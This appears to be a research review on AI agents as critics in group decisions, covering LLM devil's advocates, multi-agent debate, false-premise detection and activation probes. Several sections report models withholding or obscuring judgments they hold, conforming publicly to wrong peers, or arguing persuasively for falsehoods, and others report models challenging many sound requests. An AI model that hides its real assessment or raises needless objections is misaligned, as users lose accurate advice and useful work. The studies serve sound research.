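In the pump company, the person with the doubt might be the most junior one in the room. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group had to choose a new team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to make a bold choice, so the two sides usually disagreed.

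Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an agent built on GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, the agent did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. The table shows the juniors' average results. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7, and a higher score for marginalisation is worse.

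| Juniors' results | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors liked having an agent that raised counterarguments of its own. It made the atmosphere more open and the juniors more satisfied, but they felt no safer disagreeing. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which tested a similar system, also quotes a junior who was glad not to be the only one with a different opinion.

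When the AI instead relayed the junior's views, juniors felt less safe and more marginalised than with no AI, although the researchers had expected anonymity to protect them. Juniors wrote more, which Lee and colleagues describe as increased participation. But the juniors sent about the same number of messages, and the increase in length was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only twelve juniors tried each version, so all these averages are uncertain.

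The interviews help explain the result. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the agent relayed the junior's view, the junior watched the others ignore it and couldn't defend it without revealing whose it was, whereas nobody's feelings depended on the response to the agent's own points. Juniors also had to wait up to eight messages for the agent to speak, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

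Lee and colleagues presented a person's sincere view as a machine's, and people often dismissed it. This fits well with Nemeth's finding that people took a scripted argument seriously when it was presented as a person's sincere view. However, Lee and colleagues did not post the same message under both labels, so the rewording and the delay may also have weakened the message.

Neither version seems to have changed many decisions. Across the experiment, about 80 percent of the groups' choices matched what the seniors preferred.

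### A facilitator without the answer

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on decisions. In an online chat, 138 groups of three strangers had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The task was a hidden profile. Of each candidate's ten attributes, every member saw four that the whole group shared and two that nobody else had. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, four compared with three for each of the others.

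In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 acted as a facilitator. It saw only the candidate ratings that people mentioned in the chat and did not know who the best candidate was. After new messages arrived, one copy of the model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, another copy wrote the message. Devil's advocacy scored highly when people agreed quickly and nobody had raised an objection.

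Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) agreed on the best candidate. When the whole group saw a facilitator's messages, 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) did, and another 26 of 46 did when each member had a private facilitator. Taking both kinds of facilitator together, the odds of success were 2.7 times as high as without one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.6.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the devil's advocate, because every facilitated group could receive all three interventions. Devil's advocate messages reached 76 percent of people with a shared facilitator and 56 percent of those with a private one, yet accuracy was exactly the same. This is only weak evidence that the messages added little, because the two arrangements also differed in other ways.

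The summaries may explain much of the effect. Nearly all participants received them, and the example in the researchers' prompt lists and counts each candidate's exceptional attributes. Participants knew that the right choice was the candidate with the most exceptional ratings, so a complete summary would practically give them the answer.

The facilitator also helped groups agree. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator. Members of facilitated groups also sent about 60 percent more messages expressing agreement. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from bringing together groups that would otherwise have split, whereas a devil's advocate is meant to raise disagreement.

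The task was easier than the pump company's in two ways. Each member's own information favoured a different candidate, so the groups began with real disagreement. The facilitator also had a list of which subjects each person had private information about, such as teaching or funding. At the pump company, nobody has told the model that the web manager knows how many people visit the online manual.

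Of the three interventions, the nudge is probably the closest to a naive question, because it prompts the group for missing facts without opposing the plan. Groups with a shared facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one.

### Critics among models

A team can also have models argue with each other and read only the result. The simplest way to combine several models is a majority vote. If three models each have a 60 percent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, so it doesn't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as assuming that customers read the manual.

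In a debate, the models read each other's answers and reasons, revise their own, and then vote. This helps if more majority votes change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Suppose the first vote is right on 80 of 100 questions. If debate corrects a tenth of the wrong answers but also changes one in 20 of the right answers to wrong ones, the group gains two questions and loses four, which leaves it right on 78.

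Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that this happens often with small, older models. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

| Test | Groups that did worse after debate | Largest fall (points) | Largest rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
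| Common sense | 10 of 10 | 8.0 | none |
| General knowledge | 7 of 10 | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| School mathematics | 4 of 10 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

Many of the changes were small enough to be chance, but the largest drops were not. Models often gave up a correct answer after reading a wrong one, even in groups where strong models outnumbered weak ones. The instructions may have encouraged this, because Wynn and colleagues told each model to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and update its answer, and didn't tell any model to object. Their results are a warning about discussion in general, but weaker evidence about assigned critics.

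Debate did far better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which used logic puzzles about who is lying. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Each model first worked out everyone's role alone. The models then debated the characters one at a time and voted, with GPT-5 breaking ties. On puzzles with four characters, the share of completely correct solutions rose from 17 percent in the first vote to 69 percent after debate. With eight characters, it rose from 3 to 36 percent.

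Some of this gain may come from the extra time spent on each character, or from GPT-5. Still, the puzzles suit debate because a model can check another's reasoning step by step. Arguments about common sense are harder to check, so a model may be more likely to go along with the others.

Wu and colleagues also found that when most of the group was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from the majority's answer to the right one 34 percent of the time, while the smaller Flash-Lite did so less than 4 percent of the time. These switches were rare, but they contributed more to accuracy than any other change of position. The strength of the models mattered more than the rules of the debate, and showing the models each other's confidence or adding another round made little difference.

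An explicit critic can help when the group's job is to judge something. In *DEBATE* (2024), several models score computer-written text, and one is told to criticise the others' arguments. This method beat the best earlier ones on two standard collections of human ratings, one for summaries and one for conversations. The result also depended on how long the models argued and what character the critic had.

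An opponent can also do harm by arguing persuasively for something false. Wynn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna in which one model calmly gave a true answer and another argued confidently and emotionally for a false one. The judging model often chose the false answer with high confidence. A red team that wins by persuasion could therefore lead a group away from a good plan. It is safer to have the red team check something, such as whether the translated manual would reduce support calls.

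### Whether people discount a view nobody holds

The experiments with models only partly support the objection to assigned dissent. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the seniors openly said that they gave the agent's words less weight because it was a machine. But in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, people generally answered the devil's advocate, and some said that it made good points. They tended to give up on it when it repeated itself or kept asking about information they couldn't get. Those are problems with the quality of its objections, which a better model could presumably improve.

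Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, found that people still engaged with objections when they came from an AI agent. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students reviewed their work alone, a third followed written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and a third received objections from an AI agent speaking for groups such as city staff or older residents.

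The students knew that a model had invented these objections, but they still marked about half of them as useful and a quarter as not useful. One said it was hard not to think about them "because they have some validity". On average, students with the agent edited 1.9 of their ideas, those with the written prompts edited 1.6, and those who worked alone edited 0.5. The difference between the agent and the written prompts was not significant, so much of the benefit may come from seeing the right questions, regardless of who or what asks them.

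This suggests that the kind of objection the critic raises matters. Nemeth's explanation applies best to arguments about what someone ought to believe, such as how much an injury is worth, where a speaker's conviction is itself a reason to think again. The question "Has anyone checked whether customers read the manual?" depends much less on conviction. The web manager can answer it with a number, which is the same whether a colleague, a devil's advocate or a program asked.

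Lee and colleagues' agent usually asked questions and the seniors still ignored it, which is some evidence against this reading. But their groups were choosing between a safe option and a bold one, so no fact could have settled the choice. A better test would have a sincere colleague, an assigned critic and a model each ask the same factual question, and would record how often the group looks up the answer.

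An objection can also help people who already agree with it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth herself says that a single challenge to a majority "liberates people", as Asch had found. The juniors who welcomed the AI's counterarguments seem to have felt something similar, though they didn't send more messages. So a critic that the majority ignores might still help a support lead who has privately wondered about the manual. If nobody has wondered about it, the critic has to persuade the majority.

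### What the critic is told to oppose

A more serious problem for naive questions is that an assigned critic usually works within the choices it is given. Córdova and colleagues prompted the devil's advocate to state the group's current favourite, pick another candidate and argue strongly for it. At the pump company, where the team prefers the cheaper vendor, an agent with these instructions would argue for the faster one. The team would debate the vendors and pay one of them without finding out that nobody reads the translation.

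Chiang and colleagues' experiment had the same limit. Their advocate was instructed to challenge a prediction, so it could argue that a defendant would or wouldn't reoffend, but nobody had asked it whether a group of strangers should predict this from eight facts about a person.

Han and Martelaro designed their agent partly to help students rethink the goal of the project, which experienced designers had told them was important. But students in all three groups reported little change in how they saw the goal, and those with the agent mostly revised the ideas they already had. The session lasted only about 90 minutes, which may have been too short for anyone to want to start again.

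The students could also mark parts of their design as closed to further criticism, and eleven of the fifteen who worked with the agent did. Some protected the decision to use AI or a chatbot. This is a sensible way to keep a critic from becoming tiresome, but it lets people exempt the assumptions they have stopped noticing. The product team, for example, could ask for harsh criticism of both vendors and mark the translation itself as settled.

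A better prompt would specify what the critic should attack. "Give the strongest reasons for not translating the manual at all" would probably elicit a mention of the missing readers, but only someone who already doubted the project would think to write it. A general instruction, such as "question the purpose of this request", doesn't require that doubt, and a company could attach it to every request. The model would have permission to object, but it would still have to come up with the question about readers by itself.

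## Whether the doubt is missing or only unspoken

A model that recommends a vendor without mentioning the manual's readers may have detected the problem and left it out, or it may never have detected it. The reply looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. If training for approval taught the model to leave out doubts, developers could get it to state them by changing the reward or the prompt. If the model never detected the problem, permission to object wouldn't help, and developers would have to build the ability to notice such problems or rely on people to find them.

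In an intermediate case, a model may produce the doubt as soon as someone asks "What does this request take for granted?" but not before. The doubt may not have existed until then, so calling it hidden would be odd. It would still be easy to obtain with a standing instruction.

### What models say when someone asks

The simplest test compares a model's ordinary answer to a question with its reply when asked directly whether the question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, ran this test on ten models with 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked directly, most of the models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions. When the models simply answered the questions, none asked for clarification on more than about 5 percent of them.

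Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that said "ambiguous" at random 70 percent of the time would label about 70 percent of the ambiguous questions correctly. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

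VagueBench, the set of deliberately vague requests, has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of them, and both thought that at least 96 percent needed a question. Qwen3.5-27B asked one about 2 percent of the time. The researchers call this "behavioural suppression", but the judges could see the complete version of each request and the model couldn't. The comparison therefore shows that the requests were missing information, but it doesn't show that the model noticed.

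*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) has much better evidence, and it comes from recent models. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a language model conference. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and he kept them out of the search results, so every question should have looked open. He asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether each question had already been studied. Then he made them answer yes or no in a fresh session with the same search results.

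GPT-6 Astra said "no" to 98 percent of the questions, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers stated plainly that the question was open. Most of the rest granted that the exact question was open but described related work as having answered most of it. Across the six models, the gap between the two rates ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points. When Zyskind supplied a paper that did answer a question, the models said so plainly in 88 to 100 percent of their ordinary answers.

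Hedging could reflect real uncertainty that a forced yes or no hides. In a version where every model read the same papers, Astra's estimate of the chance that a question had already been studied averaged 25 percent, which justifies some caution. But on a larger set of questions, models put that chance at 10 percent or less in 210 cases, and in 127 of those the model's ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question. Closely related work seems to cause much of the hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, hedged answers fell from 61 to 33 percent, while the models rated over 90 percent of the questions as open with either paper.

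The gap was larger in more capable models. Across 22 models that read the same papers, capability correlated with the size of the gap at 0.81 and with accurate judgments at 0.65.

Because the models reliably gave their judgment when asked for it separately, Zyskind built each answer from a template that states that judgment first and then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered. With the template, Astra's share of clear answers rose from 8 to 95 percent. Telling the models to begin with their judgment raised the average only from 52 to 63 percent, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound half-answered.

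Language models labelled the answers in this study, and the practical harm may be modest, because other models playing researchers who had read the answers almost never recommended dropping a project. The study still provides the clearest case of a model obscuring a judgment it had available. However, the user in the study had already asked whether the question was open, whereas nobody at the pump company has asked whether customers read the manual.

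### When the request gives the model enough to proceed

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested whether a model corrects a falsehood that a request takes for granted. They gave Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, 25 falsehoods, each presented in five ways. In four of the versions, the prompt put the falsehood forward, for example by citing an invented source, and then asked for the truth. The model got between one and four of the 25 facts wrong, depending on the version. In the fifth, the prompt included the falsehood in a question about something else, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France, and the model went along with 18 of the 25.

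The model could correct most of these errors when asked for the truth, but usually didn't when the question was about something else. The vendor request has the same structure, because it asks about vendors and assumes the readers exist. However, Davide and Collovà changed both the wording of the falsehood and the topic of the question, so it's unclear which had the larger effect. They also tested only one small model on 25 facts.

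Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, suggests that the correction fails to appear because a model may check a request mainly when it lacks something it needs to answer. Madiraju took school mathematics problems and attached questions that contained an invented premise. For a problem that gave no prices, one premise was that a man called Jones was born in Ohio. Asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that it had no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied by 14 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price was not in the problem.

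Across four small open models, a usable premise made the models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that they couldn't answer. Madiraju cautions that nobody had told the models to reject premises in the question, and that people normally accept what a questioner stipulates, so computing $42 may just be cooperative.

Even on that reading, the result counts against the idea that models are full of suppressed doubts. A model needs only two bids and a manual to pick a vendor, so nothing in the request would prompt a check, and the model would have no doubt to express. Forcing the check isn't straightforward either. Madiraju told one small model to label each question, before responding, as one to answer, ask about or reject. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 percent, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30 to 5 percent. A stronger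 model or a better prompt might do well, but Madiraju tried only one model and one prompt.

### Reading a premise that nobody states

Asking a model directly whether it has doubts can create them, so researchers who want to know what it represents before anyone asks have to look at its internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined a model's activations while a group pressed it to change its answer.

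Ni and Zou used questions that take two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country that has the Sagrada Família, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. They call Spain the bridge, and it never appears in the conversation. The model first answers alone. Then three scripted peers, like the accomplices in Asch's experiment, all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asks the model to answer again. The peers' answer has its own bridge, Italy, which they don't mention either.

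Ni and Zou read the bridge with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model is poised to output. A model processes text in layers, and the lens uses each layer's average effect on the final output to turn that layer's numbers into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. They took the reading just as the second answer began. They counted the bridge as present if it ranked in the top 100 of a vocabulary of at least 128,000 word pieces, then subtracted the rate at which an unrelated bridge of the same kind met that test. They had fixed the layers and the hypotheses in advance, using other facts.

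The table covers four open models. The readings come from runs in which the model gave in to its peers, and are measured in percentage points above the unrelated bridge. For the last two columns, Ni and Zou hid the model's own first answer from it.

| Model | Gave in (%) | Reading of the original bridge | Gave in, first answer hidden (%) | Reading, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 85 | 89 | 43 |
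| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 24 | 36 | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 22 | 73 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 3 | 71 | 25 |

In three of the models, runs that had switched to the peers' answer still represented the original premise. Llama barely did so until the researchers hid its first answer. The last column also shows that a model can work out the bridge, Spain, from the question rather than from its own earlier "Madrid", even while it gives the group's answer.

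Hiding the first answer also raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of conformity from 8 percent to 89 percent. Seeing its earlier answer apparently helped the model resist. An assistant that receives the pump company's request has no earlier answer to see, so the 89 percent figure may be more relevant.

How often the models gave in also depended on what the peers asserted. When the peers asserted the wrong bridge outright, Gemma gave in 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when they asserted only the wrong answer. For the larger Qwen, the figures were 49 and 39 percent. When the peers stated the right bridge and then a wrong answer, three of the four models gave in at most 8 percent of the time. A group that agrees on a false premise seems at least as persuasive as one that agrees on a false conclusion, which is a problem if models are to ask naive questions about shared premises.

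The signal is weak. If the bridge has to rank in the top 10, the reading drops to 12 points for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. The test also works only on facts the model already knows, which made up 3 to 9 percent of the collection. Almost no models were fooled about capitals, so the results come mainly from other facts, such as the country in which a person was born.

Ni and Zou report several failures. They first tried to read the model's preferred letter in a multiple-choice test. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer. The readout never ranked the model's own letter first in 1,000 cases, so it evidently couldn't detect a disagreement they knew was there. They also let copies of each model debate freely and compared the majority of stated answers with a majority based on lens readings. In the first round,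 the stated answers were slightly more accurate in all four models (76 percent versus 71 percent in Qwen3.5-4B), so recovering the unspoken answers would not have helped those groups.

### What a readable premise shows about belief

A model that represents Spain while answering "Rome" does not necessarily believe that the answer is Madrid. The question mentions a famous church in Barcelona, so the model could represent Spain just from processing the question. In runs where the model gave in to its peers, it also represented the bridge behind their answer (Italy for "Rome"), by 40 points above the control in Qwen3.5-4B and about 20 in Gemma. If representing something meant believing it, these models would on average have held two incompatible beliefs. Ni and Zou say that "dissent" in their title refers to a represented premise.

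A low reading also proves little. When a coordinator told the models to give a particular answer regardless of what they believed, the original bridge fell to 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to 4 or less in the others, although they had all just answered correctly. A model that has been told what to say may not compute its own answer.

Changing a model's internal state to see whether its answer changes is more informative. Ni and Zou took runs where the model had given in and pushed the activations towards the original bridge. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely next word in 41 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 percent for an unrelated bridge. The intervention made no difference in Gemma or Llama. So in the Qwen models, the premise was still connected to the answer it supports.

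Davide and Collovà instead erased the direction in Minerva's activations that corresponds to the false word, such as "Newton" in a question about the year Newton published the theory of relativity. They tested this on the 25 of Minerva's 29 wrong answers in which the lens still ranked the true word among the top ten. It corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse, while erasing a random direction corrected none. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to tell true premises from false ones. The probe was right 77 percent of the time, but erasing the direction it relied on corrected nothing, so information can be readable in a model without affecting what the model says.

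Belief may not matter much for the practical question. A developer who wants a model to speak up needs information that the model can use, and these interventions show that in some small models it remains usable after the model has gone along with a falsehood. However, the experiments covered only facts that the models had learned in training and that the question called for directly. Any large model has presumably learned that people often ignore manuals, but none of these experiments tested whether a request to translate a manual activates that knowledge.

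### How much withholding a group can survive

Withholding means stating the majority's answer while giving a different one in private. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out how much withholding a group can tolerate before a correct minority disappears.

Suppose nearly all the agents in a large group hold the wrong answer and a small share, Z, hold the right one. Each agent sees the statements of at least three others, so an agent with the right answer almost always faces a wrong majority. It withholds its answer with probability c, and if it does, it adopts the majority's answer with probability a. The minority therefore loses a fraction c × a of its members through withholding in each round.

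With probability 1 − c, the agent speaks up, which has two effects. Its statement prompts others to reconsider. Let ρ be the chance that an agent reconsiders when everyone it sees disagrees with it, and let r be the chance that reconsidering leads to the right answer. One dissenting statement then wins over ρr agents on average. But the speaker is also surrounded by disagreement, so it reconsiders too and ends up wrong with probability ρ(1 − r). The net gain from speaking is

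γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

Putting the two together, each round multiplies the minority by about

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The minority grows if this is greater than 1, which requires (1 − c)γ to exceed c × a. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if ρ is 1 and r is 0.8, then γ is 0.6. If agents adopt half of the answers they state against their own view, a is 0.5 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The correct minority grows by about 16 percent per round in a group that withholds 40 percent of the time, which is below the threshold, and shrinks by about 17 percent per round in one that withholds 70 percent of the time.

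If agents never adopt what they merely say, a is zero and c* is 1, so even rare candour is eventually enough for the right answer to spread, as long as reconsidering tends to lead to it. But if nobody has the doubt, Z is zero and stays at zero at any value of c, even when people or models are encouraged to speak up, because nobody makes the statement that would prompt the others to reconsider.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on a hidden profile task. Agents in groups of five chose between two job candidates over three rounds. In each round, an agent gave a public answer and could reveal one private fact. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its answer, promising that nobody on the panel would see it. Some groups were told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Others were warned that the team valued cohesion and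 that contradicting the team would have negative consequences, and the rest received neither instruction.

The honesty instruction reduced withholding and increased what groups gained from discussion, while the cohesion instruction did the opposite. The further a group's withholding rate was above its own threshold, the less the group gained. This pattern held on HiddenBench, the set of 65 hidden profile tasks, and on a medical set. It was unclear on a third set, where reconsidering tended to lead away from the right answer. The theory underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority because it doesn't account for new facts coming out.

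Turning reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting available, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested but had no consistent effect on withholding. With reasoning on, agents were generally more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private, and they tended to share facts that supported their own choice and keep back those that pointed to the right one.

One experiment bears on whether doubts are missing or only unspoken. For four models, it replaced every public answer with the agent's private one, so that no agent could withhold its view. This helped only GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four. The other three, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private. When the experiment instead made every agent state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared, which confirms that spoken dissent matters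 when agents have any.

The estimated withholding rates probably exaggerate silent disagreement. They include every round in which an agent stated the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the round before, even if the agent had been persuaded by then. Mansuri and colleagues also don't claim that a private answer is what a model believes, since it is still a reply to a prompt.

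*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports higher figures, with 64 to 94 percent public conformity across eight models and 100 scenarios, and calls the result pluralistic ignorance. But according to Ni and Zou, that study assigned the agents their private opinions. It shows that models will conceal a doubt they were given, but not whether they have doubts of their own.

### Facts without a question

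On HiddenBench, as in other hidden profile tasks, agents often had no disagreement to hide. To trace the failure, Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, made each agent use its first message to share all the information it had. On 18 of the tasks, this raised accuracy from 4 to 93 percent for groups of GPT-4.1 agents and from 17 to 98 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Instructions worked less well than forced disclosure. A single GPT-4.1 agent with all the facts scored 73 percent on three tasks. On the same tasks, groups scored 37 percent when the researchers told them that members might hold different information, and 47 percent when told to share everything. The better models sometimes asked what the others knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest accuracy after discussion at 67 percent, would point out that a fact was new to it and ask for more.

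A fixed discussion procedure made the agents much more accurate. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 4 to 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no extra training and without telling the agents that their information differed. These models could find a reason for doubt when the procedure required one, but rarely looked for one otherwise. This falls between missing doubt and unspoken doubt, and it suggests that developers can achieve a lot by making the search for doubts routine.

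The procedure can only bring out information that some agent already has. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes a similar point about ambiguity, arguing that what matters for a particular model is which possible meanings it can recognise. A model with information about the cast of only one version of *The Jungle Book* has nothing to clarify when asked who voiced the snake. The model at the pump company hasn't seen the web manager's figures, so it can't recognise that the team's premise is false and can at most detect that nobody has mentioned checking.

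## Whether models can tell when a question is needed

If the pump company has its model routinely look for doubts, the model will question the translation, but it may also question the order for printer paper and the date of the staff party. People soon stop reading such objections. A model that challenges every request is about as useless as one that never challenges any. A better measure than the number of questions a model asks is its discrimination, which is how much more often it challenges flawed requests than sound ones.

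Measuring discrimination takes both kinds of request, which Ask-F1 on HiL-Bench doesn't cover.

### Telling a model to check every premise

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 120 questions that rest on a false presupposition and 120 sound ones. They came from CREPE, a collection of real questions posted to a Reddit forum for simple explanations, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. Wagner tested the model under two prompts. The first only asked for an answer. The second also told the model to briefly point out any false assumption in the question instead of answering.

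With the ordinary prompt, the model challenged none of the false premises. With the added instruction, it challenged 74 percent of them, but it also challenged 57 percent of the sound questions, objecting, for example, that headlights are not mandatory during the day and that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, challenged 76 percent of the flawed questions and 78 percent of the sound ones, so its challenges did not help distinguish between them.

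Suppose a user asks Llama 100 questions, of which 25 are flawed. The model rightly challenges 0.74 × 25, or about 18, and wrongly challenges 0.57 × 75, or about 43. Its precision is therefore about 30 percent, when challenging questions at random would give 25. In general,

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are flawed, h is the rate at which the model challenges flawed requests, and f is the rate at which it challenges sound ones. If only 5 in 100 requests are flawed, precision falls to 6 percent, and the user gets about 15 needless challenges for every useful one.

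Even when a model challenges a question that does contain a false premise, it can misidentify the mistake. Wagner used another model to compare the challenges with CREPE's reference corrections, and only 53 percent of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched. Of the 61 or so challenges in the example, about 10 would properly correct a real mistake. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the automatic comparison misses some paraphrases.

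### Using a signal from inside the model

The ask-or-guess rule depends on the model's chance of being right, which is usually estimated from its confidence in its own words. Wagner found that this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but is the wrong signal for flawed questions because it barely separates questions that deserve an answer from those that don't. For example, a model can fluently explain why something happens even when it doesn't happen.

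Wagner measured this with AUROC, the chance that a signal rates a randomly chosen flawed question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the CREPE questions, confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58 across five models. Asking the models whether a premise was sound scored 0.67 at best, and one model did worse than chance because it rated nearly every question sound.

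On CREPE, a probe applied before the model started to answer scored between 0.69 and 0.73, and a simpler method based on average activations scored between 0.74 and 0.78. These scores are moderate, but they are more trustworthy than the 0.97 to 0.99 that probes reached on SelfAware, an older set. The answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware differ so much in topic that a program using only their words scores 0.87, compared with 0.59 on CREPE.

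Wagner then used the probe to choose which prompt each question got. The 35 percent of questions that the probe rated most suspicious got the prompt with the instruction to check, and the rest got the ordinary prompt. Llama challenged 42 percent of the flawed questions and 14 percent of the sound ones. When Wagner chose the same share of questions at random, the figures were 26 and 20 percent, so the improvement came from the probe and not just from checking less often.

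With 25 flawed questions in 100, the gated model makes about 10 right challenges and 10 wrong ones, which raises precision from 30 to 50 percent. Wagner's abstract describes this as tripling precision, which these figures don't support. Gating also makes the model miss more than half of the false premises. Four of the five models could meet a stricter limit, answering fewer than 15 percent of false-premise questions, only by turning away at least three quarters of the sound questions.

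The five models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and Wagner tested the gate on only two of them. Larger models may well judge premises better. The result still shows why an instruction such as "question our assumptions" can disappoint, because it makes the model more likely to object without helping it tell which assumptions are bad. The instruction to ask had a similar effect on VagueBench.

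### How leading models do without the instruction

Stronger models tend to make the opposite mistake. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. In one, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue has no data on type size. Each request came with the relevant records but no instruction to look for problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 60.0 percent of the flaws, GPT-5.5 59.6 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 19.1 percent.

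False alarms were rare. On 400 pairs of requests, each with a flawed and a sound version, the 11 models together challenged 49.45 percent of the flawed versions and 0.55 percent of the sound ones. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which covers longer conversations about images, reports needless corrections on only about 1 percent of sound turns. Some models corrected false premises less often after the first one. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a small model that runs on the user's device, the model held back on 31 percent of questions with false premises and 0.7 percent of answerable ones.

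The table applies the precision formula to these rates. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Challenged when flawed | Challenged when sound | Precision if 25 in 100 are flawed | Precision if 5 in 100 are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, forum questions, told to check | 76 | 78 | 25 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, forum questions, told to check | 74 | 57 | 30 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, forum questions, gated by the probe | 42 | 14 | 50 | 14 |
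| On-device model, false-premise questions | 31 | 0.7 | 94 | 70 |
| Eleven models, recommendation requests | 49 | 0.55 | 97 | 83 |

As with CIGAsk, false alarms matter most when most requests are sound. The tests are not equally hard, because CREPE's false premises are mistakes that real people made, while many of *RPCBench*'s flaws contradict a record that the model is given. Models also wrote *RPCBench*'s flawed requests and graded the replies, although two human annotators agreed with the grades on 83 percent of a sample.

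Models noticed only 10 percent of requests that simply left out something necessary, a weakness that matters for naive questions but doesn't show in the averages. They noticed 77 percent of requests that depended on information the system didn't have, and 63 percent of those that contradicted themselves or the records. Chen and colleagues treat the missed omissions as the main failure. That may be a little harsh for films and books, where a wrong guess does the user little harm and guessing would often be the better choice under the ask-or-guess rule. A wrong guess about a translation contract can do more harm, and the vendor request, like the requests models usually missed, leaves something out without contradicting anything.

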